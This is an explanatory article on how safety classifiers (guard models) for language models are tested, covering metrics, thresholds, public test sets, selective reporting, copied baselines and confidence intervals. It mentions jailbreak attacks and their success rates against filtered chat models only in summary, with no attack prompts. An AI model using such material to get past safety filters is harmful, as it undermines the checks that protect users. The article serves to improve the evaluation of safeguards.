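# Statistical rigor and selective reporting in tests of AI safety classifiers

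## What is a safety classifier, and how is it tested?

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail model, is a model that labels a prompt or response harmful or harmless. It runs alongside a large language model that answers users, and its label determines whether a user's message reaches that model or whether the reply reaches the user. OpenAI, Meta, Google, NVIDIA, IBM and Alibaba all offer such classifiers. The paper introducing a new classifier usually includes a table in which it scores higher than its rivals. How well the table supports that claim depends on what the scores measure, how many examples were tested, who labeled them, and how the authors chose which results to report.

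### Where a classifier sits and what it decides

A developer can use a classifier to check prompts before they reach the main model, to check the model's answers before they reach the user, or to do both. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison run in partnership with NVIDIA (which makes several of the tools compared), calls these the input guard and the output guard. Blocking a bad prompt early saves the cost of running the main model. The output guard is meant to catch harmful answers to prompts that looked harmless.

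*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an open classifier of the same name, distinguishes three tasks: detecting whether the user wants something harmful (prompt harm), whether the main model's reply is harmful (response harm), and whether the model declined to help (refusal detection). Refusal needs its own label because a harmless reply may or may not be a refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the model may explain how or may decline to discuss violence. Both replies are harmless, but only the explanation is useful.

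Annotators who label "response harm" for different test sets may be answering different questions. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SimpleSafetyTests*, note that a classifier can judge the prompt alone, the response alone, or the response in light of the prompt. They prefer the last because harm arises only when a model complies with an unsafe request. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had annotators judge question and answer as one unit, so that a good answer could neutralise a dangerous question. Rao and colleagues told their annotators to ignore the question when judging the response.

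A filter can greatly change a system's behaviour. Rao and colleagues sent jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past safety training, to a chat model called Tulu 2. The attacks succeeded 79.8% of the time without a filter and 2.4% of the time when WildGuard filtered both prompts and responses. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.4%, or one of 250 prompts.

### From four counts to a score

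To test a classifier, researchers run it on labelled examples and compare each verdict with the gold label, the label they treat as correct. The outcomes fall into four cells, which together make up a confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 200 prompts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 harmful prompts | 60 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| 120 harmless prompts | 15 (false positives) | 105 (true negatives) |

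Four measures follow from it.

- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful: 60 / 75 = 80%.
- Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags: 60 / 80 = 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 15 + 20) = 0.774, which papers usually print as 77.4.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the classifier flags: 15 / 120 = 12.5%.

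The 105 prompts that the classifier rightly let through appear in neither precision, recall nor F1.

Many classifiers first compute a number between 0 and 1 and flag whatever lies above a threshold. Suppose the matrix above belongs to a threshold of 0.5. Moving it might give this:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
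| 0.3 | 72 of 80 | 36 of 120 | 66.7% | 90% | 76.6 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 60 of 80 | 15 of 120 | 80% | 75% | 77.4 | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 44 of 80 | 4 of 120 | 91.7% | 55% | 68.8 | 3.3% |

Lowering the threshold either raises recall and the false positive rate or leaves them unchanged. Precision usually falls, while F1 can rise or fall. When the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.3, F1 barely changes although the number of false alarms more than doubles, so a reader who sees only F1 would think the classifier performs about the same at both thresholds.

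The effect in real comparisons can be larger. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 classifiers, including Alibaba's Qwen Guard, whose labels are safe, unsafe and controversial. Counting "controversial" as safe gave a recall of 46.75% and a precision of 89.12%, while counting it as unsafe gave a recall of 83.97% and a precision of 68.79%. The paper counted it as unsafe, which ranked Qwen Guard first by recall instead of tenth. The paper's counts also imply that this choice raised the false positive rate from about 7% to about 46%.

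AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids dependence on a single threshold by summarizing precision and recall over every possible threshold. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) reports it alongside F1. On the paper's own test set, OpenAI's moderation service had an AUPRC of 0.895 but an F1 of 0.34. The service mostly ranked harmful examples above harmless ones, but its threshold was presumably far too high for those labels. Calculating AUPRC requires the classifier's scores, though, and many commercial services return only a verdict. For that reason, *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports only F1, recall and the false positive rate.

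Precision and F1 also depend on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. On 4,000 prompts of which 7% are harmful, the invented classifier at threshold 0.5 flags 210 of the 280 harmful prompts and 465 of the 3,720 harmless ones. Recall and false positive rate are unchanged, but precision drops from 80% to 31% and F1 from 77 to 44. An F1 of 70 on one test set may therefore be a better result than an F1 of 85 on another.

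### The public test sets

Many papers use the same few datasets. The counts below come mostly from Rao and colleagues' appendix. They give the size of each dataset as researchers score it, which is often smaller than the published version.

| Test set | Examples scored | Share harmful | Origin | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 prompts (full test half: 5,083) | 13% (full: 7%) | Real users' prompts to the Vicuna chatbot demo, 2023 | Four of the researchers; an automatic filter cleared the rest as harmless |
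| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 texts | 31% | Web text from Common Crawl, and model-generated text | OpenAI's annotators, using OpenAI's categories |
| Aegis | 359 prompts (full test part: 1,199 items) | 65% (full: 53%, plus 12% "Needs Caution") | Prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data; the full part adds replies from the model Mistral | 12 annotators, at least three labels per item |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 prompts | 100% | The authors' own writing | Harmful by design; at least three people checked each |
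| HarmBench, prompts | 239 prompts | 100% | The authors' own writing | Harmful by design |
| HarmBench, responses | 602 prompt–response pairs | 45% | Chat models' replies to plain and jailbreak prompts | Rao and colleagues do not say |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompt–response pairs | About 45% of prompts, 17% of responses | Synthetic prompts, with replies from a range of models | Crowdworkers, three per pair |
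| XSTest | 450 prompts | 44% | The authors' own writing | The authors, by design |
| XSTest-Resp | 446 responses | 17% | Models' replies to XSTest prompts | Crowdworkers |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 pairs, sampled from 33,400 | 57% | Replies from the model Alpaca-7B to prompts meant to provoke harm | A pool of over 70 crowdworkers |
| SafeRLHF | 2,000 responses | 50% | Replies to the BeaverTails prompts | Human annotators |

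Several of these sets began as tests of chat models. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviours, written to find out which attacks could make a chat model carry them out. Rao and colleagues used 239 of them as prompts for a classifier to flag. The resulting set, like SimpleSafetyTests, contains no harmless prompts, so a false alarm is impossible, precision is always 100%, and a program that flagged every input would get a perfect F1. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for false alarms with 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as a question about killing weeds in a garden. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts to catch a model that lets everything through.

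ToxicChat is the only set here that aims to reflect the true rate of harm among real users, but it exists in two versions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, used Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, to set aside prompts that looked plainly harmless, and estimated from a trial that this missed 1 toxic prompt in 48. They score tools only on the prompts that people labelled, while Artificial Analysis used all 5,083. The additional prompts are labelled harmless, so they can only add false positives, and a tool's F1 on the full version cannot be higher than on the human-labelled part.

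Real traffic may contain even less harmful content. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, the paper behind OpenAI's moderation service, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that 3.4% of randomly sampled production text deserved at least one undesired label. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of sampled user prompts. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to what share of flags would be mistaken in live use.

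Even a paper's basic counts can be inconsistent. Rao and colleagues report 5,299 labels for WildGuardTest, but three labels on each of 1,725 pairs come to 5,175 at most. For XSTest-Resp, their main text lists 368 harmful and 78 harmless responses, while their appendix reverses the two numbers. The appendix is more likely to be right, since most XSTest prompts are safe.

### Reading a results table

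The standard table has tools as rows, test sets as columns, an average at the end, and the best score in each column in bold. This excerpt gives Rao and colleagues' F1 scores for prompt harm, with GPT-4 as a general-purpose model that they instructed to act as a classifier:

| Tool | ToxicChat | OpenAI Mod. | Aegis | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 47.1 | 76.1 | 71.8 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 77.0 |
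| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 70.0 | 67.5 | 84.8 | **100** | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | **73.0** | 74.7 | 82.9 | 99.0 | 70.5 | 80.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 25.4 | **79.0** | 31.9 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 84.4 | **100** | **100** | 84.6 |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 72.1 | **89.4** | 99.5 | 98.9 | **86.1** |

WildGuard has the best average but leads on only one of the five test sets. Its margin over GPT-4 is 1.5 points, and two thirds of that comes from the 359 prompts in Aegis. Bold type marks the highest score, however small the gap. The difference between 99.5 and 100 on SimpleSafetyTests is one prompt out of 100, and the difference between 98.9 and 100 on HarmBench is five out of 239.

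The average gives each column the same weight, so 100 hand-written prompts count as much as 2,853 from real users. Artificial Analysis weights its three test sets equally to stop ToxicChat from dominating. Harsh and colleagues pooled their examples instead, and 85% of the pool came from a single source. Neither method is wrong, but equal weighting measures average performance across test sets, while pooling measures it across individual examples.

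An average can also hide differences that would matter to most operators, such as whether a classifier tends to miss attacks or to block harmless prompts. The two Aegis-Guard models, which differ in whether their training treated "Needs Caution" examples as harmful, both average 80.0. In the jailbreak trial with Tulu 2, the Defensive version let 12.4% of attacks succeed and caused refusals on 16.0% of harmless prompts, while the Permissive version let 32.7% of attacks succeed and caused refusals on 3.6% of harmless prompts.

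Percentages in the surrounding text are worth checking against the table. In their abstract, Rao and colleagues report improvements of "up to 26.4%" on refusal detection and "up to 3.9%" over GPT-4 on prompt harm. The first is a relative improvement (88.6 against 70.1, a gap of 18.5 points), and the second is a difference in points (85.5 against 81.6).

### Chance and choice

A test set is a sample, so another set of prompts collected in the same way would have given somewhat different scores. Statisticians call this sampling error. Any mistakes in the labels, which annotators often disagree about, add further error.

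A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from testing on a limited sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. In the invented example, recall was 60 out of 80, or 75%, and the interval runs from roughly 65% to 83%. The calculation treats the examples as random draws from a larger population, which is reasonable for ToxicChat but harder to justify for a hundred prompts that a few researchers made up.

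A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference or relation. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. For example, Harsh and colleagues compared the size of their 14 classifiers with their recall and found a correlation of 0.21 with a p-value of 0.48. If size had no bearing on recall, a correlation at least that strong would still appear in about half of such samples. The p-value is not the probability that size is irrelevant, and a high p-value does not establish that it is. With only 14 models, the correlation would have had to exceed about 0.53 to be significant. Harsh and colleagues nevertheless describe an "inverse correlation", although the correlation they report is positive.

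Neither tool helps if the results are reported selectively. Selective reporting means choosing what to report, or how to analyse it, based on the results. A team might run ten test sets and print the six on which its classifier wins, or try several thresholds on the test data and keep the one with the highest F1. This can happen without dishonesty, because each choice can look reasonable on its own. For instance, both ways of counting Qwen Guard's "controversial" label are defensible, but one ranks the same model first and the other ranks it tenth. Harsh and colleagues printed the figures for both, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on this choice. Readers could not have seen this from a table with only one set of figures.

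## What do papers on safety classifiers report, and what do they leave out?

To judge whether a result could be due to chance or to the authors' choices, a reader needs to know how many examples each score is based on, how much the score might change on another sample, how the authors set the threshold, and where the scores for competing classifiers came from. The papers discussed here report their scores in full but give much less of this information.

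### WildGuard's results

Rao and colleagues' comparison of WildGuard with other tools became a model for later papers, some of which reuse its test sets and settings. The team tested prompt harm, response harm and refusal detection on ten public benchmarks and on WildGuardTest, which it built itself. These are the main F1 scores:

| Task | Test data | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Best open rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
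| Prompt harm | Average of 5 public sets | 86.1 | 84.6 | 80.0 |
| Prompt harm | WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |
| Response harm | Average of 4 public sets | 82.4 | 82.0 | 80.9 |
| Response harm | WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Refusal | XSTest-Resp | 92.8 | 98.1 | 74.3 |
| Refusal | WildGuardTest | 88.6 | 92.4 | 73.1 |

WildGuard leads open rivals on refusal detection by 15 points or more, which is probably too much to be due to chance. Its results are much closer to GPT-4's. It leads GPT-4 in three of six comparisons, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.4 points, and trails in the other three, by 1.9, 5.3 and 3.8. Rao and colleagues summarise this as beating GPT-4 or performing on par with it. They report the 1.5-point lead as 1.8%, which is a relative figure.

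GPT-4's score also depends on its prompt. Rao and colleagues tried various prompts and kept the one that performed best, a choice that favors GPT-4. But they report no confidence intervals or significance tests for any of the main scores, and readers most need these for the leads of about one point.

### Four reports side by side

Three later reports come from large companies. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces the Alibaba classifier that Harsh and colleagues tested as Qwen Guard. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from another Alibaba group, Alibaba-AAIG, introduces a classifier that can explain its verdicts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models that label text according to a written policy that the operator supplies.

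The table below compares these reports with WildGuard's. It covers four prominent reports rather than a random sample, so it cannot show how common a practice is in the field.

| | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | 10 public, 1 own | 14 English prompt or response sets, plus Chinese and multilingual ones | 3 | 19 named sets, 2 custom ones |
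| Main rivals | 10 open classifiers, a keyword filter, OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4 | 7 open classifiers | 4 models, all OpenAI's | 11 open classifiers |
| Intervals, tests or repeated training runs for the main scores | None | None | One gap called not significant, with no test named | None |
| Threshold or decision rule | Model outputs a label | Three labels, with the better of two readings chosen for each test set | Model applies a written policy, which differs between test sets | 0.5 for prompts, 0.8 for responses |
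| Rivals' scores | Own runs | Apparently a mixture of copied scores and own runs | Own runs | Apparently own runs |
| Test sets by the same team or company | WildGuardTest, XSTest-Resp | "Think", PolST | Internal set, 2022 moderation set | Three S-Eval sets, BreakShell, the Qwen Team's "Think", 2 custom ones |

OpenAI comes closest to a statistical statement. On its 2022 moderation set, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9 and an internal model called Safety Reasoner had 82.8. OpenAI calls this difference not statistically significant, without naming a test or giving an interval. It is less careful about its internal set, where a model must label a text correctly under several policies at once. It says both gpt-oss-safeguard models outperform the much larger gpt-5-thinking on this set, where the smaller of the two scored 43.6% and gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. OpenAI does not give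 the number of examples, so readers cannot tell whether the 0.4-point difference is more than noise.

The reports also differ in how much they disclose about decision rules. Alibaba-AAIG's experimental setup gives the two thresholds but not how the team chose them. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a small classifier with several outputs, reports combining two of those outputs into the final verdict because that rule gave the best average F1.

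Newer papers also highlight very small gaps between classifiers. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its classifier, ARBITER, came second on the Aegis 2.0 test set, 0.31 points behind the leader. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces LR-Guard, a faster model trained from ARBITER. LR-Guard scored 88.87 on WildGuard's prompts, against 89.44 for a rival, CoLaGuard. If both scores come from the full test set of 1,725 prompts, the gap is roughly eight to ten prompts. A test set of this size is too small to support the precision implied by two decimal places.

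### Copied and rerun baselines

A paper can obtain a rival's score by running the rival or by copying a published number. LR-Guard's authors say openly that they use the reported results for CoLaGuard and one other classifier. In other papers the reader has to compare tables. Here are WildGuard's F1 scores in three reports:

| Test set | Rao and colleagues | Qwen Team | Alibaba-AAIG |
|---|---|---|---|
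| ToxicChat | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| Aegis | 89.4 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench, prompts | 98.9 | 98.9 | – |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.9 | 88.9 | 87.4 |
| HarmBench, responses | 86.3 | 86.3 | – |
| SafeRLHF | 64.2 | 64.2 | 92.6 |
| BeaverTails | 84.4 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| XSTest-Resp | 94.7 | 94.7 | 91.7 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 75.4 | 75.4 | 71.5 |

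All eleven scores in the Qwen Team's column match the originals. The team's refusal results suggest that it copied scores, although running the same model on the same data could also have produced the matches. For refusal, the team reports precision, recall and F1 for its own models but only F1 for WildGuard. One of those F1 scores is 93.3 on XSTest-Resp, where Rao and colleagues report 92.8 for WildGuard and 93.3 for a variant in their ablation table. But the team must have run WildGuard on "Think", because it made that test set itself. The report therefore probably mixes copied and new scores without marking which are which.

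A classifier's scores can change a lot when another team runs it, as Alibaba-AAIG's results show. The largest difference is on SafeRLHF, where WildGuard's score rises from 64.2 to 92.6. Every other classifier in both Alibaba reports also scores much higher there (Llama Guard 3 goes from 45.2 to 88.9), so the two teams almost certainly used different examples or labels under the same dataset name. The drop on ToxicChat may have a similar cause, since the longer version of that set tends to lower F1. On WildGuardTest's prompts, the difference is only 1.5 points, but this exceeds WildGuard's 1.0-point lead over GPT-4 on the same set.

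Scores for Qwen3Guard also differ, both between reports and within one. With "controversial" counted as unsafe, the largest version scored 91.4 on Aegis in the Qwen Team's report and 88.7 in Alibaba-AAIG's. Within the Qwen Team's report, the middle-sized version has an F1 of 85.6 on WildGuardTest's prompts in the main table and 88.4 in a later one. The average in the main table is consistent with the lower figure.

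Classifiers that read a policy are also harder to compare, because the tester must choose the policy. OpenAI wrote a short policy for ToxicChat, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 79.9 with it. For consistency, Alibaba-AAIG gave the same model the annotation standards behind YuFeng-XGuard's training data, and it scored 71.0. Some of that gap may come from the version of ToxicChat used. But a model is likely to do worse when it must apply a competitor's definition of harm to a test set labelled under yet another definition.

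Neither approach is clearly better. Copying a rival's reported results keeps the settings its developers chose, but also brings in any differences in data and scoring. Rerunning the tools tests them all on the same examples, but the result depends on how well researchers set up other developers' tools. *UniGuard* (2026), which compares a small classifier with six open models and two commercial ones, reduces this risk by using the decoding settings that the open models' developers recommend.

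Setting up a rival method properly can take a lot of work. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to resist attacks spread over several messages, and retrained rival defences on the same data. Their defence is built into the chat model and is not a separate classifier, but tests of classifiers face the same problem. When they switched from a Llama model to a Qwen model, four of the rival methods did no better than the untrained model until the team reconfigured them. One needed a higher learning rate and more passes through the data, and another needed a different selection of training examples. Without these changes, the paper would have reported a much larger lead over the four methods.

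### Test sets made by the winning team

All four reports in the audit table include test data that the same team or company helped to make. There can be good reasons for this. The Qwen Team built "Think" to test whether classifiers can judge the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which older sets do not cover. But a single home-made set can account for much of the lead in an average. The following figures come from recalculating three published averages without one such set:

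| Comparison | Set left out | Published averages | Averages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard v. GPT-4, public response sets | XSTest-Resp | 82.4 v. 82.0 | 78.3 v. 80.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B v. PolyGuard, Chinese prompts | PolST | 85.1 v. 68.4 | 83.4 v. 78.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B v. Qwen3Guard-8B, responses | S-Eval | 85.7 v. 82.6 | 84.9 v. 85.9 |

In the first and third comparisons, a different classifier takes the lead. Rao and colleagues count XSTest-Resp as a public benchmark because its prompts come from XSTest, but they generated the responses and collected the labels themselves. PolST is the Qwen Team's in-house set on politically sensitive topics. Rival classifiers score between 5.7 and 48.3 on its prompts, presumably because most of them have no harm category for these topics. Without PolST, Qwen3Guard still leads, but by 4.9 points instead of 16.7.

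S-Eval is more closely tied to YuFeng-XGuard, the classifier under test. Alibaba-AAIG took YuFeng-XGuard's harm categories from S-Eval and used the S-Eval dataset as a key part of its training data. Five of the classifier's core contributors are also authors of S-Eval. Qwen3Guard's figures in the third row are calculated with "controversial" counted as safe. Counting it as unsafe raises Qwen3Guard's published average to 83.6, but its average without S-Eval is then 84.4, slightly lower than YuFeng-XGuard's.

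These recalculations show that two of the three leads depend on data from the team that claims them. They do not settle which classifier is better, because leaving out a set after seeing the results is also selective.

### How common the omissions are

Several reviews have looked at reporting habits more widely, although they cover benchmarks and alignment papers in general and not papers that introduce classifiers.

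The largest review, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), examined 445 benchmarks from the literature on machine learning and language processing. It found that statistical testing was rare, while about half of the articles discussed whether their benchmark measured what it was meant to. The review covered mainly academic work and may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review. That matters here because three of the four reports in the audit table come from companies.

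Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of cases with one of two outcomes, such as harmful or harmless. They say these benchmarks typically give a single number without a confidence interval, but they don't count how many omit the interval. Such rates are the easiest scores to put an interval around, because the calculation can be done with only the rate and the number of examples. They also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out.

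*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contains a much smaller audit, in which none of the ten alignment papers cites an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt by outsiders to make a system fail) of its central claim. In a separate scoring exercise, papers from every area scored near zero on a measure of how they account for uncertainty. They discussed limitations but rarely quantified them. The measure checks for structured lists of uncertainties and numerical estimates of remaining risk, so a paper with ordinary error bars could still score badly.

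Formal reviewing rules do not explain the omissions well. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reproduces a checklist under which authors should report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind a paper's main claims. They should also state what kind of variation the error bars capture, such as the choice of test examples or the random starting point of training. A company that publishes its own technical report does not have to satisfy such a checklist.

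Custom is probably one reason papers leave out error bars. The Qwen Team says it generally follows WildGuard's settings for its English tests, and its main tables have the same form, with one F1 score per cell and an average at the end. The cost of training could explain why teams do not train a large classifier several times, but it is a weak reason for leaving out sampling error. The checklist mentions simple formulas, library functions and the bootstrap (recalculating a score on many random resamples of the test data) as ways to compute error bars. All of these can work from predictions a team already has.

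Leaving out confidence intervals matters more in some papers than in others. Harsh and colleagues rank 14 classifiers by recall without intervals, but they tested on 43,393 harmful examples. With that many examples, sampling error is less than half a point either way, and the two closest classifiers in the ranking are 1.6 points apart. Their decision about the "controversial" label changed one classifier's recall by 37 points, so intervals would have shown little of the main uncertainty.

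### Papers that report uncertainty

Ma and colleagues report their results more fully. Their main table compares two versions of their defence with six competing defences on five sets of attack conversations, and an appendix repeats every score with a 95% confidence interval. They also give the number of conversations in each set (516, 785, 500, 1,400 and 537) and explain how they calculated each interval.

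The intervals affect how some of the results should be interpreted. On the Qwen model, the better version of the defence averaged 93.4% safe answers (±0.9 points), against 85.7% (±1.2) for the rival with the highest average. That lead is well beyond sampling error. On attacks written by people, which the team considers the hardest set, the same version scored 75.2% (±3.6) and another rival 70.9% (±3.8). Ma and colleagues say that these two are not separated, despite the gap of more than four points. They also say that readers should treat the other version of their defence as comparable to the strongest rival on the Qwen model, not better.

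The reported sample sizes also show that one score for the untrained Llama model is based on 300 conversations, while the other methods had 537. The appendix notes this difference.

The intervals account for the choice of test conversations but still leave out variation between training runs. The judge, a model that decides whether each answer is safe, adds its own errors, although the team repeated the safety tests with five other judges. The team writes in the main text that the method leads on every safety set, and claims in the abstract that it has the strongest safety in a controlled comparison. The caveats are in the appendix, so readers who skip it will not learn that some of the leads are unresolved.

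Warning readers that confidence intervals are missing takes less work than reporting a full set of them. At least one public leaderboard for guard models carries a warning that it publishes neither intervals nor sample sizes, and that small differences in rank may therefore not be statistically significant.

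## How precise is a score on a few hundred labelled examples?

Readers can work out many of the missing confidence intervals themselves. Recall and the false positive rate are proportions, so if the examples are independent, the uncertainty of each depends only on its value and the number of examples used to calculate it. An interval for F1 takes a little more work.

### The standard error of a proportion

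Suppose a classifier catches a share p of n harmful prompts. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured share and the true one, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the usual 95% interval is the score ± 1.96 standard errors. The hypothetical classifier that caught 60 of 80 harmful prompts has a standard error of 4.8 points and an interval from 65.5% to 84.5%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for tests of language models and suggests reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

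Because n is under a square root, an interval half as wide takes four times as many examples. For a recall of 80%:

| Harmful examples | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 11.1 points |
| 100 | ± 7.8 points |
| 300 | ± 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.5 points |
| 6,000 | ± 1.0 point |

Recall is measured only on the harmful examples, so its margin of error depends on how many of them the test set contains. ToxicChat's full test set has 5,083 prompts, but only 362 (about 7%) are toxic, so a recall near 80% is uncertain by about four points either way. The false positive rate has a much smaller margin of error because it is measured on the 4,721 harmless prompts. If the rate is 5%, the interval is ±0.6 points. Measuring a recall near 80% to within one point would take about 6,100 toxic prompts, and finding that many would mean labelling more than 85,000 prompts like ToxicChat's.

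### Scores near 100%

The usual interval fails for very good classifiers. When a classifier catches every prompt, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, even though 100 prompts can't prove that the classifier never misses. With 97, 98 or 99 catches out of 100, the interval extends above 100%.

The problem goes beyond these visibly absurd cases. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual interval for large samples. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They accept the method for tests with thousands of examples but advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred. Many test sets in safety classifier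 papers are about that size.

Two older methods work better. The usual interval takes its standard error from the measured share. The Wilson interval instead considers every possible true value, calculates the standard error which that value would produce, and keeps the value if the measured share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With z = 1.96, this gives

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

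The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities (the chances of each possible number of catches) instead of the normal curve. It excludes a possible true value only if that value would give a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, a probability below 2.5%. This guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but the intervals are usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one that treats all true values as equally likely beforehand. For 60 catches out of 80, Wilson's interval runs from 64.5% to 83.2% and Clopper–Pearson's from about 64% to 84%. All three methods nearly agree in this case, and the choice matters mainly for scores near 0% or 100%.

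### One hundred harmful prompts

The problem is clearest in SimpleSafetyTests, because it has only 100 prompts and several tools score close to 100. All the prompts are harmful, so precision is always 100% and F1 = 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. A reader can therefore use Rao and colleagues' published F1 scores to calculate how many prompts each tool missed.

| Tool | F1 | Missed | Usual interval for recall | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
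|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Aegis-Guard Defensive | 100 | 0 | 100–100% | 96.3–100% | 96.4–100% |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 1 | 97.0–101.0% | 94.6–99.8% | 94.6–99.97% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 99.0 | 2 | 95.3–100.7% | 93.0–99.4% | 93.0–99.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 95.8 | 8 | 86.7–97.3% | 85.0–95.9% | 84.8–96.5% |

A tool that catches all 100 prompts could still have a true recall near 96%. Only two prompts separate the top four tools, and the intervals are no basis for preferring one of them. F1 also makes weak tools look better on a set like this. OpenAI's moderation service scored 63.0 but caught only 46 of the 100 prompts.

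No interval can make up for the set's lack of harmless prompts, which lets a program that flags everything match GPT-4's perfect score.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a classifier for jailbreaks and similar attacks, reports results on 156 Russian dialogues that the team had set aside before development. The classifier has an F1 of 0.874 on the 85 harmful responses alone, but 0.691 on all 156, because it flagged 56% of the 71 harmless ones. The paper gives intervals of 44.8% to 67.3% for the false positive rate and 14.8% to 32.3% for the miss rate, which match Wilson's formula. Both intervals are wide, but even a false positive rate of 44.8% would be severe over-blocking on this set, so the small number of harmless examples doesn't explain the problem.

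### Intervals for F1

The standard error formula for a proportion does not apply directly to F1, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Harmless prompts that the classifier correctly passes do not count towards F1, so adding 10,000 easy ones to a test set would not reduce the uncertainty in the score. That uncertainty depends on the other three counts, which depend mostly on how many harmful examples the set contains.

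A quick way to get an interval for F1 is to start from J = TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is a proportion. The invented classifier had 60 true positives, 15 false positives and 20 false negatives, so J is 60 out of 95, and Wilson's interval for it runs from 53.1% to 72.2%. Because F1 = 2J / (1 + J), the matching interval for F1 runs from 69.4 to 83.8. The classifier's F1 of 77.4, from 200 labelled prompts, is uncertain by about seven points either way. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) compares four ways to compute this interval and, for test sets of 100 examples or fewer, recommends the two that use Wilson's approach.

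The same calculation gives a rough interval for published scores. WildGuard's F1 of 70.8 on ToxicChat is uncertain by three to four points either way, depending on how its errors divide between misses and false alarms. The tool with the highest score there, Aegis-Guard Permissive, is 2.2 points ahead. (Whether such a lead is real is a question for a paired comparison, which can detect smaller differences than two separate intervals can.)

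A researcher who has the individual predictions can use the bootstrap instead:

1. List every test example with its gold label and the classifier's verdict.
2. Draw as many examples as the list contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate F1 on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat several thousand times, sort the results, and take the range that leaves 2.5% of them on each side.

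Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions but allows it for more complicated scores, and F1 is one of those. If the test's builders fixed the number of harmful examples in advance, it makes sense to resample the harmful and harmless examples separately.

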